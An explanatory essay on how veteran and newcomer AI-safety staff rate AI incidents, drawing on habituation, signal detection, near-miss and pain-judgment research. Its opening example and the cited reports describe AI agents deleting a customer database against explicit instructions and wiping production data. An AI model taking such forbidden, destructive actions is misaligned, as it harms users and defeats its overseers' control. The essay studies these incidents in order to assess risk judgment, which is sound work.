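# Fresh-Eyes Comparisons of Veteran and Newcomer Judgments of AI Incidents

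## What a veteran–newcomer comparison measures

In a veteran–newcomer comparison, a group with long exposure to AI misbehavior and a group with little judge the same AI incidents. An AI incident here means an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm by acting in a way its developers or users did not intend. In an invented example, a company asks an AI agent (a model that can run commands and operate software by itself) to tidy up a server, and the agent deletes a customer database despite instructions not to touch it. Staff restore the data from a backup the same evening. Twenty people who have just started work in AI safety give the incident an average rating of 3.8 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (extremely serious). Twenty colleagues who have spent years reading reports of such failures give it an average of 3.1. The veteran–newcomer gap, which is the newcomers' mean rating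 minus the veterans', is 0.7.

One proposal is to read a gap like this as a sign of habituation. On this view, the newcomers' rating shows how the incident looks to someone who has not already seen many like it, and the veterans' rating is lower because repetition has dulled their reaction. A laboratory could repeat the comparison every year at little cost. It would also be useful because people who have grown used to something have trouble noticing that they have.

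The worry behind the proposal comes from the study of accidents. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts the sociologist Diane Vaughan's finding that NASA had repeatedly patched a known problem with the space shuttle's booster seals and, because the shuttle kept returning, had come to see the problem as an acceptable risk before the loss of Challenger in 1986. Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept departures from its own standards as normal.

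The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term to AI in 2025, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on the blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger describes a gradual over-reliance on the output of large language models, especially in agents. Companies let output that they have no reason to trust set off actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax the checks, and each "temporary" shortcut becomes the baseline for the next one. Meanwhile, agents have formatted hard drives and wiped a production database. Rehberger argues that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for proof of security. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, raised the related fear that perhaps nobody will care about prompt injection, the trick of hiding instructions in material that a model will read, without a headline-grabbing case of economic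 harm.

However, normalization of deviance happens to organizations, while severity ratings come from individuals. In *four questions for diane vaughan* (2018), an interview for the ASA Culture Section, Vaughan described the Challenger case as the production of a cultural belief in acceptable risk. People pass shared beliefs on to new colleagues, which is a problem for the proposal. *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* (Acord, 2025), an article for the US Army's safety center, quotes a warning that Robert Figlock gave to military leaders in 2005: once routine violations have become the norm, a newcomer may not see them as violations, because this is how everyone has always worked. An organization in which deviance is thoroughly normal could therefore show no gap between veterans and newcomers, because its new staff would have learned the local standard in their first weeks. Newcomers are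 useful as fresh eyes only if they are not already used to the organization's habits.

### Habituation and calibrated updating

Habituation is a narrower idea that comes from the laboratory study of reflexes. A cat turns its head when a bell rings nearby, but it turns less and less as the bell keeps ringing. If a mouse then runs past and the bell rings once more, the cat may turn again. Davis and Egger use this example in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* to explain why the decline isn't caused by dulled hearing or tired muscles. The bell still sets off the same electrical activity in the early auditory pathway, and a different stimulus still brings out the full response.

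Thompson and Spencer listed nine classic features of habituation in 1966. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth; Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) quote the revised wording in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*. The first feature defines habituation as a progressive decrease in some measure of the response, down to a steady level, when a stimulus is applied repeatedly. Three others are useful for testing for habituation. The decline is at least partly specific to the stimulus, so a new stimulus of the same general kind gets a stronger response than the familiar one. The response recovers, at least in part, when the stimulus stops for a while. And a different stimulus, presented in between, revives the response to the original one, as the mouse did for the bell, an effect psychologists call dishabituation.

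These features can help distinguish habituation from other causes of a declining response. When a thirsty rat works less and less for water, it may have habituated to the water or it may have drunk enough. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) point out in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* that tests of specificity and dishabituation can rule out satiation. In principle, the same reasoning applies to incident reviewers. A reviewer who has habituated to reports of deleted databases should still react to an unfamiliar kind of failure and rate the next deleted database higher after a break.

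Two of the remaining features complicate such a test. The first is that responses to weak stimuli habituate fastest, while responses to very intense ones may not habituate at all. Davis and Egger explain this by a second process, sensitization, which strengthens the response and can mask habituation. The veteran–newcomer gap should therefore be widest for mild incidents and might vanish or reverse for grave ones. The second feature, added by Rankin and colleagues, is that some effects last for hours, days or weeks, so a rating that stays low after a holiday does not rule habituation out. In the model that Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulate, the short-lived part of the decline fades with time, but the long-lived part depends on a learned association between the stimulus and the place where it occurs. If something similar holds for people reading incident reports, a change of setting would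 reduce habituation more than a rest would. That is a large assumption, because the model's evidence comes mostly from reflexes such as the startle of a rat.

There is a deeper difficulty. The proposal treats habituation as a fault, yet an observer who reasons perfectly would show much the same behavior. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, starts from the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaflets when something touches it. Folding costs the plant photosynthesis, so it pays to stop folding in the rain. Gershman models an organism that receives noisy signals, uses Bayes' rule to estimate the state of the world behind them, and responds in proportion to the probability that this state lies above a danger threshold. In symbols, the response is

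y = Φ((x̂ − ψ) / σ),

where x̂ is the organism's current estimate, σ its uncertainty about that estimate, ψ the threshold, and Φ the function that turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the estimate stays at 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5. While σ is 0.5, the probability of danger is about 34 percent. Once repeated mild signals have brought σ down to 0.1, it is about 2 percent. The organism has stopped responding because it has learned something. The model also produces recovery after a rest, specificity and dishabituation.

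So even if a study found all the classic features of habituation in veteran reviewers, that would not prove the veterans wrong. Gershman's result means that habituation and calibrated updating have to be distinguished by their causes, since they can look alike in behavior. Habituation, as a criticism of veterans, means that their response weakens because of repetition rather than new information about the danger. Calibrated updating means lowering or raising concern by as much as the evidence warrants. In Gershman's model, repeated signals above the danger threshold make the response grow, which gives a hint for telling the two apart. A veteran who updates well should become more worried after a run of truly dangerous incidents.

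If an agent completes 100 comparable tasks without a disaster, that is good evidence (at the usual 95 percent level) against a disaster rate above about 3 in 100. It is hardly any evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would still complete 100 tasks without a disaster nine times out of ten. The companies Rehberger describes have learned something from their experience, but they take more reassurance from it than it justifies.

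### Other explanations of the same gap

Besides habituation, the most obvious explanation for a gap between veterans' and newcomers' judgments is that veterans know more. They may know that backups of this kind nearly always work, or that the agent had access to nothing else, and so judge correctly that the deleted database mattered less than it seemed to. Knowledge can also make a veteran judge an incident more serious, since they might recognize a harmless-looking lapse as the early form of a failure that later did damage. A gap of 0.7 is the net result of all such effects.

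Selection could produce most of the gap without anyone changing their mind. Ten newcomers might give an incident three 5s, three 4s, three 3s and a 2, for a mean of 3.8. If the three who gave a 5 and one who gave a 4 leave over the next few years, perhaps because they could not bear to work on systems that alarmed them so much, the remaining six will average just under 3.2, even if each still gives the same rating as on their first day. Selection could also hide real habituation, because alarm about AI leads some people to enter the field and stay in it.

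The two groups may also use the scale differently. Someone who has read about hundreds of incidents remembers many terrible ones and may save the 5 for those. A newcomer who gives a 4 may mean "the worst thing I have seen so far". The two could agree on every practical question, such as whether to suspend the agent or tell the customer, and still differ by most of a point.

Finally, the groups may not be judging the same thing. Veterans often hear how an incident ended, or know the engineers involved, while newcomers have read a news story. The usual remedy is to give every judge the same case file, a fixed description of one incident. Judges will still differ in what they already know, and for the most part they should, because veterans' knowledge is one of the things under study.

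These explanations can all be true at once, so a single gap between veterans and newcomers is hard to interpret. "Veteran" can mean someone with years in the field, previous encounters with this type of incident, or familiarity with this particular system or site. A researcher with ten years in AI safety may never have handled a deleted database, while a support engineer six months into a first job may have dealt with forty. If habituation is specific to its stimulus, it should increase with the number of similar incidents, so the engineer is at greater risk of it. Selection works through people leaving, so it should increase with years in the field. Familiarity with the system brings useful knowledge of its quirks, along with the local habits that Figlock warned about. A study that records only years of experience cannot separate these three kinds of exposure.

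Severity needs its own question, because the answer to "How concerned are you about this incident?" also depends on how surprising the incident was and how far it changed the judge's beliefs. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that agents of this kind will sometimes ignore explicit instructions, a veteran thinks there is a 90 percent chance, and the deleted database is four times as likely if this belief is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the newcomer should move to about 63 percent and the veteran to about 97. The newcomer moves 33 points and the veteran 7, though both have drawn the right conclusion from the same event. The veteran will probably sound unmoved, but that isn't evidence of numbness, because the veteran was more worried than the newcomer before the incident and still is. A falling severity rating would be better evidence of numbness.

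### Sensitivity and criterion

Even a clean severity rating doesn't show whether the veterans are right. To find out, a study needs many case files and a reference standard, an independent measure of how serious each case was. It also needs a way to tell a more perceptive judge from one who is merely harder to alarm. Signal detection theory, which applies to any judgment based on noisy evidence, provides one. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* describes the theory's central move as separating how well a person can distinguish two states of the world from how cautiously that person responds. NYU's lecture notes, *Signal Detection Theory*, introduce it with a radiologist looking for a tumor on a scan, who can be right with a hit or a correct all-clear, or wrong with a miss or a false alarm.

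Reviewers of AI incidents are in a similar position. Suppose that, by the reference standard, 50 of 100 case files are serious and 50 are harmless, and that judges flag each file they consider serious (for example, any file they would rate 4 or 5 on the five-point scale). Newcomers flag 45 of the serious files and 20 of the harmless ones. Veteran group A flags 44 serious files and 8 harmless ones, while veteran group B flags 35 serious files and 8 harmless ones.

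Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a judge tells serious files from harmless ones. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence the judge requires before flagging a file. Both come from the hit rate H (the share of serious files flagged) and the false alarm rate F (the share of harmless files flagged). *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a standard reference for the formulas. They use the function z, which turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28.

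| | Newcomers | Veterans A | Veterans B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 45/50 = 0.90 | 44/50 = 0.88 | 35/50 = 0.70 |
| False alarm rate F | 20/50 = 0.40 | 8/50 = 0.16 | 8/50 = 0.16 |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.52 |
| z(F) | −0.25 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| d′ = z(H) − z(F) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] | −0.51 | −0.09 | 0.24 |

Newcomers flag 65 files in all, group A 52 and group B 43. Both veteran groups would therefore look less alarmed in a comparison of averages, and both would count as habituated under the proposal. But group A raises twelve fewer false alarms than the newcomers and misses only one more serious file. Its sensitivity has risen, and its criterion has risen somewhat. Group B is no better than the newcomers at telling the files apart and has only become stricter. It flags 8 harmless files and 35 serious ones, and the theory predicts that newcomers strict enough to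 flag only 8 harmless files would also flag about 35 serious ones.

Accuracy alone would hide this. Group B classifies 77 files correctly and the newcomers 75, so B scores slightly higher without being any better at telling the two kinds of file apart. With 50 files of each kind and one verdict per group on each file, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.3, so a difference of 0.6 could be due to chance. If veterans set the reference standard by deciding which 50 files were serious, other veterans will tend to agree with them and will look sensitive for that reason alone.

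Group B's result is what we would expect from habituation, but it does not prove habituation, because judges also raise their criterion on purpose. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes in its outline of the theory that an observer can adjust the criterion to the payoffs of hits and false alarms. A reviewer who has spent years chasing false alarms has a good reason to raise it.

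Whether group B's stricter criterion is a mistake depends on how common serious incidents are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Group B misses ten more serious files than the newcomers and raises twelve fewer false alarms. For this set of files, the newcomers' criterion is therefore better if a miss is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, as it surely is for most AI incidents. But half the files in this set are serious, which is an unrealistic share. If only 50 of 1,000 reports were serious and the hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, group B would still miss ten more than the newcomers (15 against 5), but it would raise 152 false alarms to their 380. Its criterion would then be better unless a miss were worse than about 23 false alarms.

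Drawing the line at 23 may be sensible for someone who sorts a company's daily flood of incident reports, but a missed case could easily matter far more than that when someone is deciding whether a model is safe to release. A veteran who does both jobs may apply the strict criterion that suits sorting reports to release decisions, where it is unsuitable.

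## Experiments on near misses and on risk learned from experience

Veterans and newcomers usually learn about a danger in different ways. A newcomer to AI safety may have read an estimate of how often agents delete files users wanted to keep. A veteran may have handled dozens of such cases and seen nearly all of them end harmlessly. Psychologists study this difference with simple gambles. In a decision from description, people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In a decision from experience, they have to rely on the outcomes they have seen themselves.

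*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) opens with doctors and parents who disagree about a childhood vaccine. A parent who looks up the side effects learns that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. The doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure follow. If the doctor worries less than the parent, that experience may be the reason.

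### Gambles read about and gambles sampled

To test the idea, Hertwig and colleagues recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read descriptions of pairs of gambles. The other half saw only two buttons, without descriptions. Each click on a button drew one outcome from the gamble behind it, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so every percentage in the table comes from 25 people. Option A always has the higher expected value (the average payoff over many plays). If a gamble's listed outcome doesn't occur, it pays nothing.

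| Option A | Option B | Chose A after reading | Chose A after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of +4 | +3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of +4 | 25% chance of +3 | 64% | 44% |
| −3 for certain | 10% chance of −32 | 64% | 28% |
| −3 for certain | 80% chance of −4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of +32 | +3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of +32 | 25% chance of +3 | 64% | 12% |

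Of the six problems, the one with a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points is most like judging AI incidents, because the possible loss is rare and large. The gamble was taken by 36 percent of the students who read about that loss and 72 percent of those who sampled. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who sample give rare outcomes too little weight.

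Much of this came from small samples. The median student drew 15 outcomes per problem, or about seven per button, and an outcome with a 10 percent chance will not appear in seven draws 48 percent of the time. As a result, 78 percent of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also counted for more than early ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59 percent.

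Neither the samplers nor the readers made much of a mistake, since the gamble with the large loss loses 3.2 points on average and the certain loss is 3. And according to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between described risks, readers give rare outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. If newcomers to AI safety resemble the readers, part of any gap between veterans and newcomers will come from newcomers overestimating the danger, so their ratings can't be assumed to be undistorted.

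The gap is also smaller than this first experiment suggested. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points when measured by how often people chose as if they underweighted the rare outcome, and 13.4 points when measured against the predictions of prospect theory. By the first measure, only 21 of 33 data sets showed a gap in the expected direction.

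The size of the gap depended heavily on the kind of choice. When one option was certain and the other risky, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, it was about 7.5 points, and by one of the two measures it almost disappeared. Deciding whether to release a model is closer to the first case, since holding the model back has a fairly certain downside and releasing it carries a small chance of disaster. Experience should distort judgment less when choosing between two safeguards that might each fail, which is closer to the second case.

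Researchers have argued about how much of the gap comes from sampling error. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, recount Fox and Hadar's suggestion that sampling error explains the gap, and look for an effect beyond it. Wulff and colleagues conclude that small samples are the largest cause but not the only one. In 36 percent of the trials in which people decided when to stop sampling, at least one possible outcome never came up. Yet in experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error, the gap still averaged 14.8 points, ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Because some of those designs had side effects, Wulff and colleagues also examined ordinary trials in which the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true probabilities. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such trials.

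A veteran incident reviewer has seen far more than 15 cases, but that solves the sampling problem only for fairly common outcomes. Seeing 200 incidents without a disaster is little evidence against a disaster rate of 1 in 1,000.

People who sample also seem to reason fairly well about what they have seen. Wulff and colleagues compared people's choices with the average payoffs in their own draws. In the median data set, people picked the option with the better average 66 percent of the time when they had seen every outcome, and 89 percent of the time when they had missed one. People who read descriptions of the options picked the one with the higher expected value only 55 percent of the time. So a veteran can respond sensibly to a long run of harmless incidents and still be wrong about the danger, because the run contained no disaster. This error is different from habituation, and a rest or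 a change of setting would not correct it.

### From choices to alarm

Experiments with gambles measure what people choose, whereas a severity rating is closer to a measure of how alarmed they are. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, connects choice and alarm to explain why the public worried so little about global warming. Weber argues that worry leads people to take precautions, and that suffering harm in person produces more worry than reading statistics does. But a rare hazard seldom causes harm, so people who rely on personal experience worry less than its probability warrants most of the time, and more than it warrants just after a disaster.

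Weber's mechanism is the extra weight that people give to recent events, but the later meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues found this recency effect only when people chose when to stop sampling, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Incident reviewers rarely decide when incidents stop arriving, so recency may affect them less than it affected the Technion students.

Weber also cites the old finding that technical experts see much less risk in nuclear power than the public does, and attributes it to familiarity. But plant engineers both know the system better and are more used to it, so this comparison cannot separate knowledge from habituation. Climate scientists are a counterexample, because they are *more* alarmed than the public about the risk they study. Weber's explanation is that some of them see the effects of warming first-hand through their work in the Arctic and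 the Pacific, they have better data, and their training leads them to trust analysis over gut feeling. Among AI veterans, a safety researcher with years in the field who makes models misbehave in tests every day may be more like the climate scientist, while an engineer whose familiarity comes from running one well-behaved agent for three years may be more like the plant operator.

People may also have a limited capacity for worry. Weber describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated several worries before and after receiving an unfavorable seasonal forecast. Their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed. If the same holds for incident reviewers, a veteran with a dozen possible AI disasters in mind might react less to each than a newcomer who has just heard of one.

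### Disasters that luck prevented

Veterans see few disasters, but they may see many incidents that could have become disasters. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure. By this definition, the deleted database is a near miss if the backup existed only because an engineer happened to make a copy that morning. If the company made and tested backups every night, luck had little to do with the recovery.

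Dillon and Tinsley suspected that organizations learn little from near misses because they count them as successes. In their first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly differently after a failure. The NASA participants evidently gave credit for luck despite working in spaceflight, even after the loss of Challenger. A study that only compared experienced raters with inexperienced ones could have missed this error, because both groups made it.

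In their next experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do. According to their online supplement, two groups in one experiment read the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph with near-miss information. That group was more likely to choose a riskier alternative. The experimenters decided who got the paragraph, so the difference cannot be due to cautious people having left, as it might be among veterans of a real organization.

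Dillon and Tinsley explain the effect by distinguishing the risk people feel from the risk they calculate. After a near miss, participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Reading a single paragraph was enough to produce this effect, so repetition cannot be the cause, even though the effect resembles habituation. A study of AI incidents could look for the same difference by asking each judge to estimate the probability of disaster as well as rate severity. If veterans and newcomers gave the same probability and agreed on how bad the disaster would be, but veterans still rated the incident as less severe, there would have to be some other explanation, such as a different use of the scale or a weaker reaction.

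Whether a near miss makes people more or less careful depends on how they interpret it, according to Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their finding that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more careful. In an article on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk, the researchers call the first kind "resilient" near misses and the second "vulnerable", and point out that the same event can often be seen either way. When a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, for example, residents can conclude that the city is safe or that it was lucky.

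The wording of a case file can therefore lead readers to see an incident as a resilient or a vulnerable near miss. "Staff restored the data the same evening" encourages the resilient reading and "The only other copy was on a laptop due to be wiped that night" the vulnerable one, though both could be true of the same incident. If the file contains only the first sentence, a veteran who knows to ask where the backup was may give a *higher* severity rating than a newcomer.

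It is less clear whether experts do read near misses in this more careful way. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from the American Industrial Hygiene Association, holds that most people find near misses reassuring and that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings. But Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that near misses can reassure people. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, their studies covered professional risk experts as well as the general public, and people who had experienced a near miss involving a flood or a possible hurricane took less protective action. Both claims can be true if safety professionals are protected by their habit of investigating near misses rather than by expertise about risk in general.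 For AI safety staff, a history of investigating incidents would then be more relevant than years in the field.

### How much reassurance is warranted

None of these experiments shows that veterans should stay as worried as they were on their first day. A run of harmless incidents is evidence of lower risk, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose a judge starts out thinking that an incident of a certain kind has a 2 percent chance of ending in disaster, and holds this view about as firmly as someone who had already seen 50 such incidents, one of them disastrous. Statisticians write this starting belief as Beta(1, 49), where the two numbers act as counts of disasters and harmless incidents. After n further incidents, d of them disasters, the judge's estimate becomes

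(1 + d) / (50 + n).

After 100 harmless incidents, the estimated chance of disaster is 1/150, or 0.67 percent. A veteran with this record should think disaster is only a third as likely as a newcomer does, if the newcomer has the same starting belief and no record. The newcomer would lower their estimate by the same amount after reading a reliable summary of the 100 cases, which is a reason to put the summary in the case file.

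The size of the reduction depends on how firmly the judge held the starting belief. A judge who began with Beta(10, 490) also put the chance at 2 percent, but based on ten times as much evidence. After the same 100 incidents, this judge should lower the estimate only to 10/600, or 1.67 percent. Two careful veterans can therefore differ by this much without either having become numb.

The calculation also shows how the estimate should change after a disaster. The table compares the Beta(1, 49) judge with one who follows a simple version of the recency rule in Weber's argument. The second judge moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward each new outcome, counting a disaster as 100 percent and a harmless incident as 0.

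| | Counts all incidents equally | Favors recent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 2% |
| After 100 harmless incidents | 0.67% | almost 0 |
| After a disaster in the next incident | 1.3% | 10% |
| After 50 more harmless incidents | 1.0% | 0.05% |

The judge who favors recent incidents looks numb before the disaster, panicked just after it, and numb again 50 incidents later. A laboratory that compared such veterans with newcomers once a year could find a large gap one year and a reversed gap the next, depending on when the last disaster happened. The judge who counts all incidents equally is still less worried after the disaster than at the start. That is justified, because one disaster in 101 incidents is a lower rate than the 2 percent this judge started with.

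So a fall by two thirds is justified after 100 harmless incidents if the incidents are alike and the judge knows only how they ended. Near misses break the second condition. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 incidents the agent would have destroyed the company's records if an engineer had not been watching, and the staff schedule puts an engineer at the screen nine times out of ten. The company had about a 12 percent chance of getting through all 20 unharmed, so its clean record was lucky but not astonishing. If a fifth of future incidents are of this kind, the chance that an incident ends in disaster is a tenth of a fifth, or 2 percent. A veteran who counts all 100 as harmless makes the same mistake as the people who rated NASA's lucky manager, and arrives at 0.67 percent, a third of the true figure.

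The first condition fails if each incident comes from a more capable system than the last. If only the latest 10 incidents involved agents comparable to the one now in use, the estimate should fall from 2 percent to 1/60, or 1.67 percent. If none did, the estimate should not fall at all, and it may have to rise, since a more capable agent can usually do more damage. The veteran needs to know why the earlier incidents were harmless. Most of the reassurance carries over to the next model if staff recovered every time from backups that no agent can reach, but not if the earlier agents left the backups intact only because they could not find them.

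## Clinicians judging patients' pain and fetal heart traces

People who review AI incidents rarely find out how serious a case was, but a nurse who rates a patient's pain can ask the patient. If the nurse rates the pain 4 out of 10 and the patient rates it 7, the patient's rating can serve as a reference standard. Researchers have also filmed patients' faces during painful movements, which lets them show many judges the same material. Psychologists have therefore scored both veterans (here, clinicians with long exposure to other people's pain) and newcomers, and compared the two groups.

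### Clinicians' ratings and patients' ratings

Health workers usually rate pain lower than patients do. *Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers* (Prkachin, Solomon and Ross, 2007) reviews some 40 years of this research. In one early study, by Teske, Daut and Cleeland, nurses and patients independently rated the patients' pain on the same scale. The nurses' ratings were lower on average, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.38. Twenty years later, Puntillo and colleagues found that emergency nurses' ratings were 54 to 68 percent of their patients'. The difference was large for abdominal problems and minimal for headaches and fractures.

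A small difference in average pain ratings can accompany a large difference in how many cases are rated severe. *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, a 2022 study of 77 emergency cases, reports a mean rating of 6.3 out of 10 for physicians and 7.0 for patients. Physicians rated 26 percent of the cases as severe (8 or more), while patients rated 48 percent as severe.

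Clinicians would underestimate some patients' pain even if they had no bias. If patients' ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and a nurse's impressions correlate with them at 0.38, as in the study by Teske and colleagues, then an impression two standard deviations above average implies a best guess of about 6.5. The best guess isn't 9 because the impressions predict ratings only weakly. A nurse who reasons this way will underrate many patients in severe pain and overrate many who feel little. Heikkinen and colleagues found roughly this pattern among men recovering from prostate surgery when they grouped the ratings into broad bands. Nurses mostly overestimated when patients reported no pain and underestimated when they reported some. Careful judges of an AI incident report with little detail should also stay near the middle of the scale. However, this caution doesn't lower the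 average rating, so it cannot explain why clinicians' ratings are lower overall.

### Does the shortfall grow with experience?

Solomon concluded in a 2001 review, *Congruence between health professionals' and patients' pain ratings*, that underestimation of patients' pain appears to grow with clinical experience. In burn units, for example, Choinière and colleagues found that more experienced nurses tended to underestimate patients' pain and less experienced ones to overestimate it. If experience only made nurses more accurate, the veterans' errors should have shrunk toward zero instead of changing direction.

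The evidence is mixed, though. Prkachin and colleagues list four studies, published between 1978 and 1997, that found no such effect. *Nurses' Assessments Versus Patients' Self-Assessments of Postoperative Pain* (2023) also found no relation between nurses' length of experience and the pain they reported seeing. Nurses with 21 to 30 years of experience did rate pain differently from their patients, which the researchers attributed to fading enthusiasm. But the study compared several experience groups, so one such difference could easily be chance.

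A much larger study found a small effect. In *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue*, Gleichgerrcht and Decety (2014) showed 1,199 physicians in South America the same 12 clips of people in pain. Physicians with more experience than the sample's average gave lower ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for age. The difference was 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen physician from the more experienced group would give a lower rating than one from the less experienced group about 55 percent of the time.

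Gleichgerrcht and Decety conclude that experience seems to desensitize physicians, but they compared different people at a single point in time. Physicians who found suffering hardest to watch may have left the profession, and older physicians trained in a different era. The study also compared physicians' ratings with each other, not with what the people in the clips said they felt, so it doesn't show which group was more accurate.

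The effect of exposure may also depend on how people are exposed. In *Does Experience Influence Judgements of Pain Behaviour?*, Prkachin, Solomon and colleagues (2001) showed observers the faces of patients with shoulder pain. Therapists who worked with pain patients gave lower pain ratings than people without such experience, but people with a family history of chronic pain gave higher ratings than people without one. Both kinds of exposure can involve seeing a great deal of pain, so repetition alone can't explain the results. Relatives see how pain affects someone at home, while therapists see many patients for short periods and often have to ask them to do things that hurt. Similarly, an AI veteran who spends months helping customers recover from failures could judge incidents differently from one who sorts hundreds of failure reports a week.

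Prkachin and colleagues describe a study in which Danziger, Prkachin and Willer tested 12 people with a rare condition that leaves them almost unable to feel pain. The patients judged filmed expressions of pain much as healthy people did, but tended to underrate injuries when the film showed no reaction from the victim. AI incident reports are often like those injury films, because they describe an event and readers have to imagine the harm. Differences in background should matter most for reports of this kind.

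### Newcomers as a baseline

These comparisons don't show which group has changed. Dirupo, Totaro and colleagues addressed this in *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* (2021) by including people from outside medicine. They asked 90 medical students and 30 people with no medical training to rate filmed expressions of pain. Of the students, 30 were in their first two years, 30 in the middle years and 30 in the last two.

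The beginners gave higher ratings than the senior students, as the habituation account predicts. But they also gave higher ratings than the people outside medicine, who did not differ significantly from the senior students. These results suggest that the beginners were unusually responsive, perhaps because people who are moved by suffering choose medicine or because the first months of training draw attention to pain. Without the outsiders' ratings, one would have concluded that medical school had dulled the seniors. New AI safety staff may be unusually alarmed for similar reasons. If so, comparing them only with their senior colleagues would overstate how far the veterans had drifted from an ordinary view.

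In a second experiment, Dirupo and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 senior students and 26 outsiders as they watched the faces. The groups' ratings again did not differ, but in two brain regions involved in responding to others' pain, activity rose less steeply with rated pain among the students. Part of their response may have weakened in a way that severity ratings alone would not reveal, though it is unclear whether such a change would affect how they treat anyone.

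### Experiments that control exposure

To find out whether exposure itself lowers judgments, researchers have to decide who gets it. Prkachin, Mass and Mercer did so in a 2004 experiment, which Prkachin and colleagues describe in their review. Observers watched brief clips of patients with shoulder pain and said whether each one showed pain. The researchers used measurements of the patients' facial movements to choose test clips showing either no pain or moderate pain. One group of observers saw only the test clips, while the other groups saw one, five or ten expressions of strong pain before each test clip.

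Exposure did not change sensitivity, so observers who had seen ten strong expressions could still tell the two kinds of clip apart as well as the other observers could. But the more strong expressions observers had seen, the stricter their criterion became, and the less willing they were to say that a face showed pain. They resembled the invented veteran group B, who told cases apart no better than newcomers but required more evidence before flagging one.

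Prkachin and Rocha (2010), in *High Levels of Vicarious Exposure Bias Pain Judgments*, again reported a bias from heavy exposure. *Facial Expression Overrides Lumbopelvic Kinematics for Clinical Judgements about Low Back Pain* similarly summarizes earlier work as showing that high exposure did not affect sensitivity but made people less likely to judge that others were in pain.

Experiments of this kind can rule out selection, which comparisons of existing staff cannot. If researchers randomly choose who watches ten strong expressions of pain, people easily moved by pain will on average be spread evenly across the groups. Nobody resigns between the exposure and the test. Small groups may still differ by chance, but a statistical test can allow for that.

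But it is less certain what the exposure changed. Observers may have habituated, but two other explanations don't require them to have become less sensitive to pain expressions. One is contrast, since a moderate grimace looks milder next to ten extreme ones. Observers could also have inferred from all the strong expressions that the experimenters wanted them to reserve "pain" for faces like those.

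In *Repeated exposure to vicarious pain alters electrocortical processing of pain expressions* (Coll, Grégoire and colleagues, 2016), one group first saw faces in intense pain and another saw neutral faces. The group that had seen pain was then less inclined to judge moderate expressions as painful. Their early brain response to faces was no weaker, but a later response, which Coll and colleagues connect with how much an expression stands out, was smaller. Similarly, a cat can stop turning toward a bell while its early auditory pathway still responds. The smaller response fits habituation, but contrast could also explain it, because a face that looks mild compared with earlier ones should stand out less.

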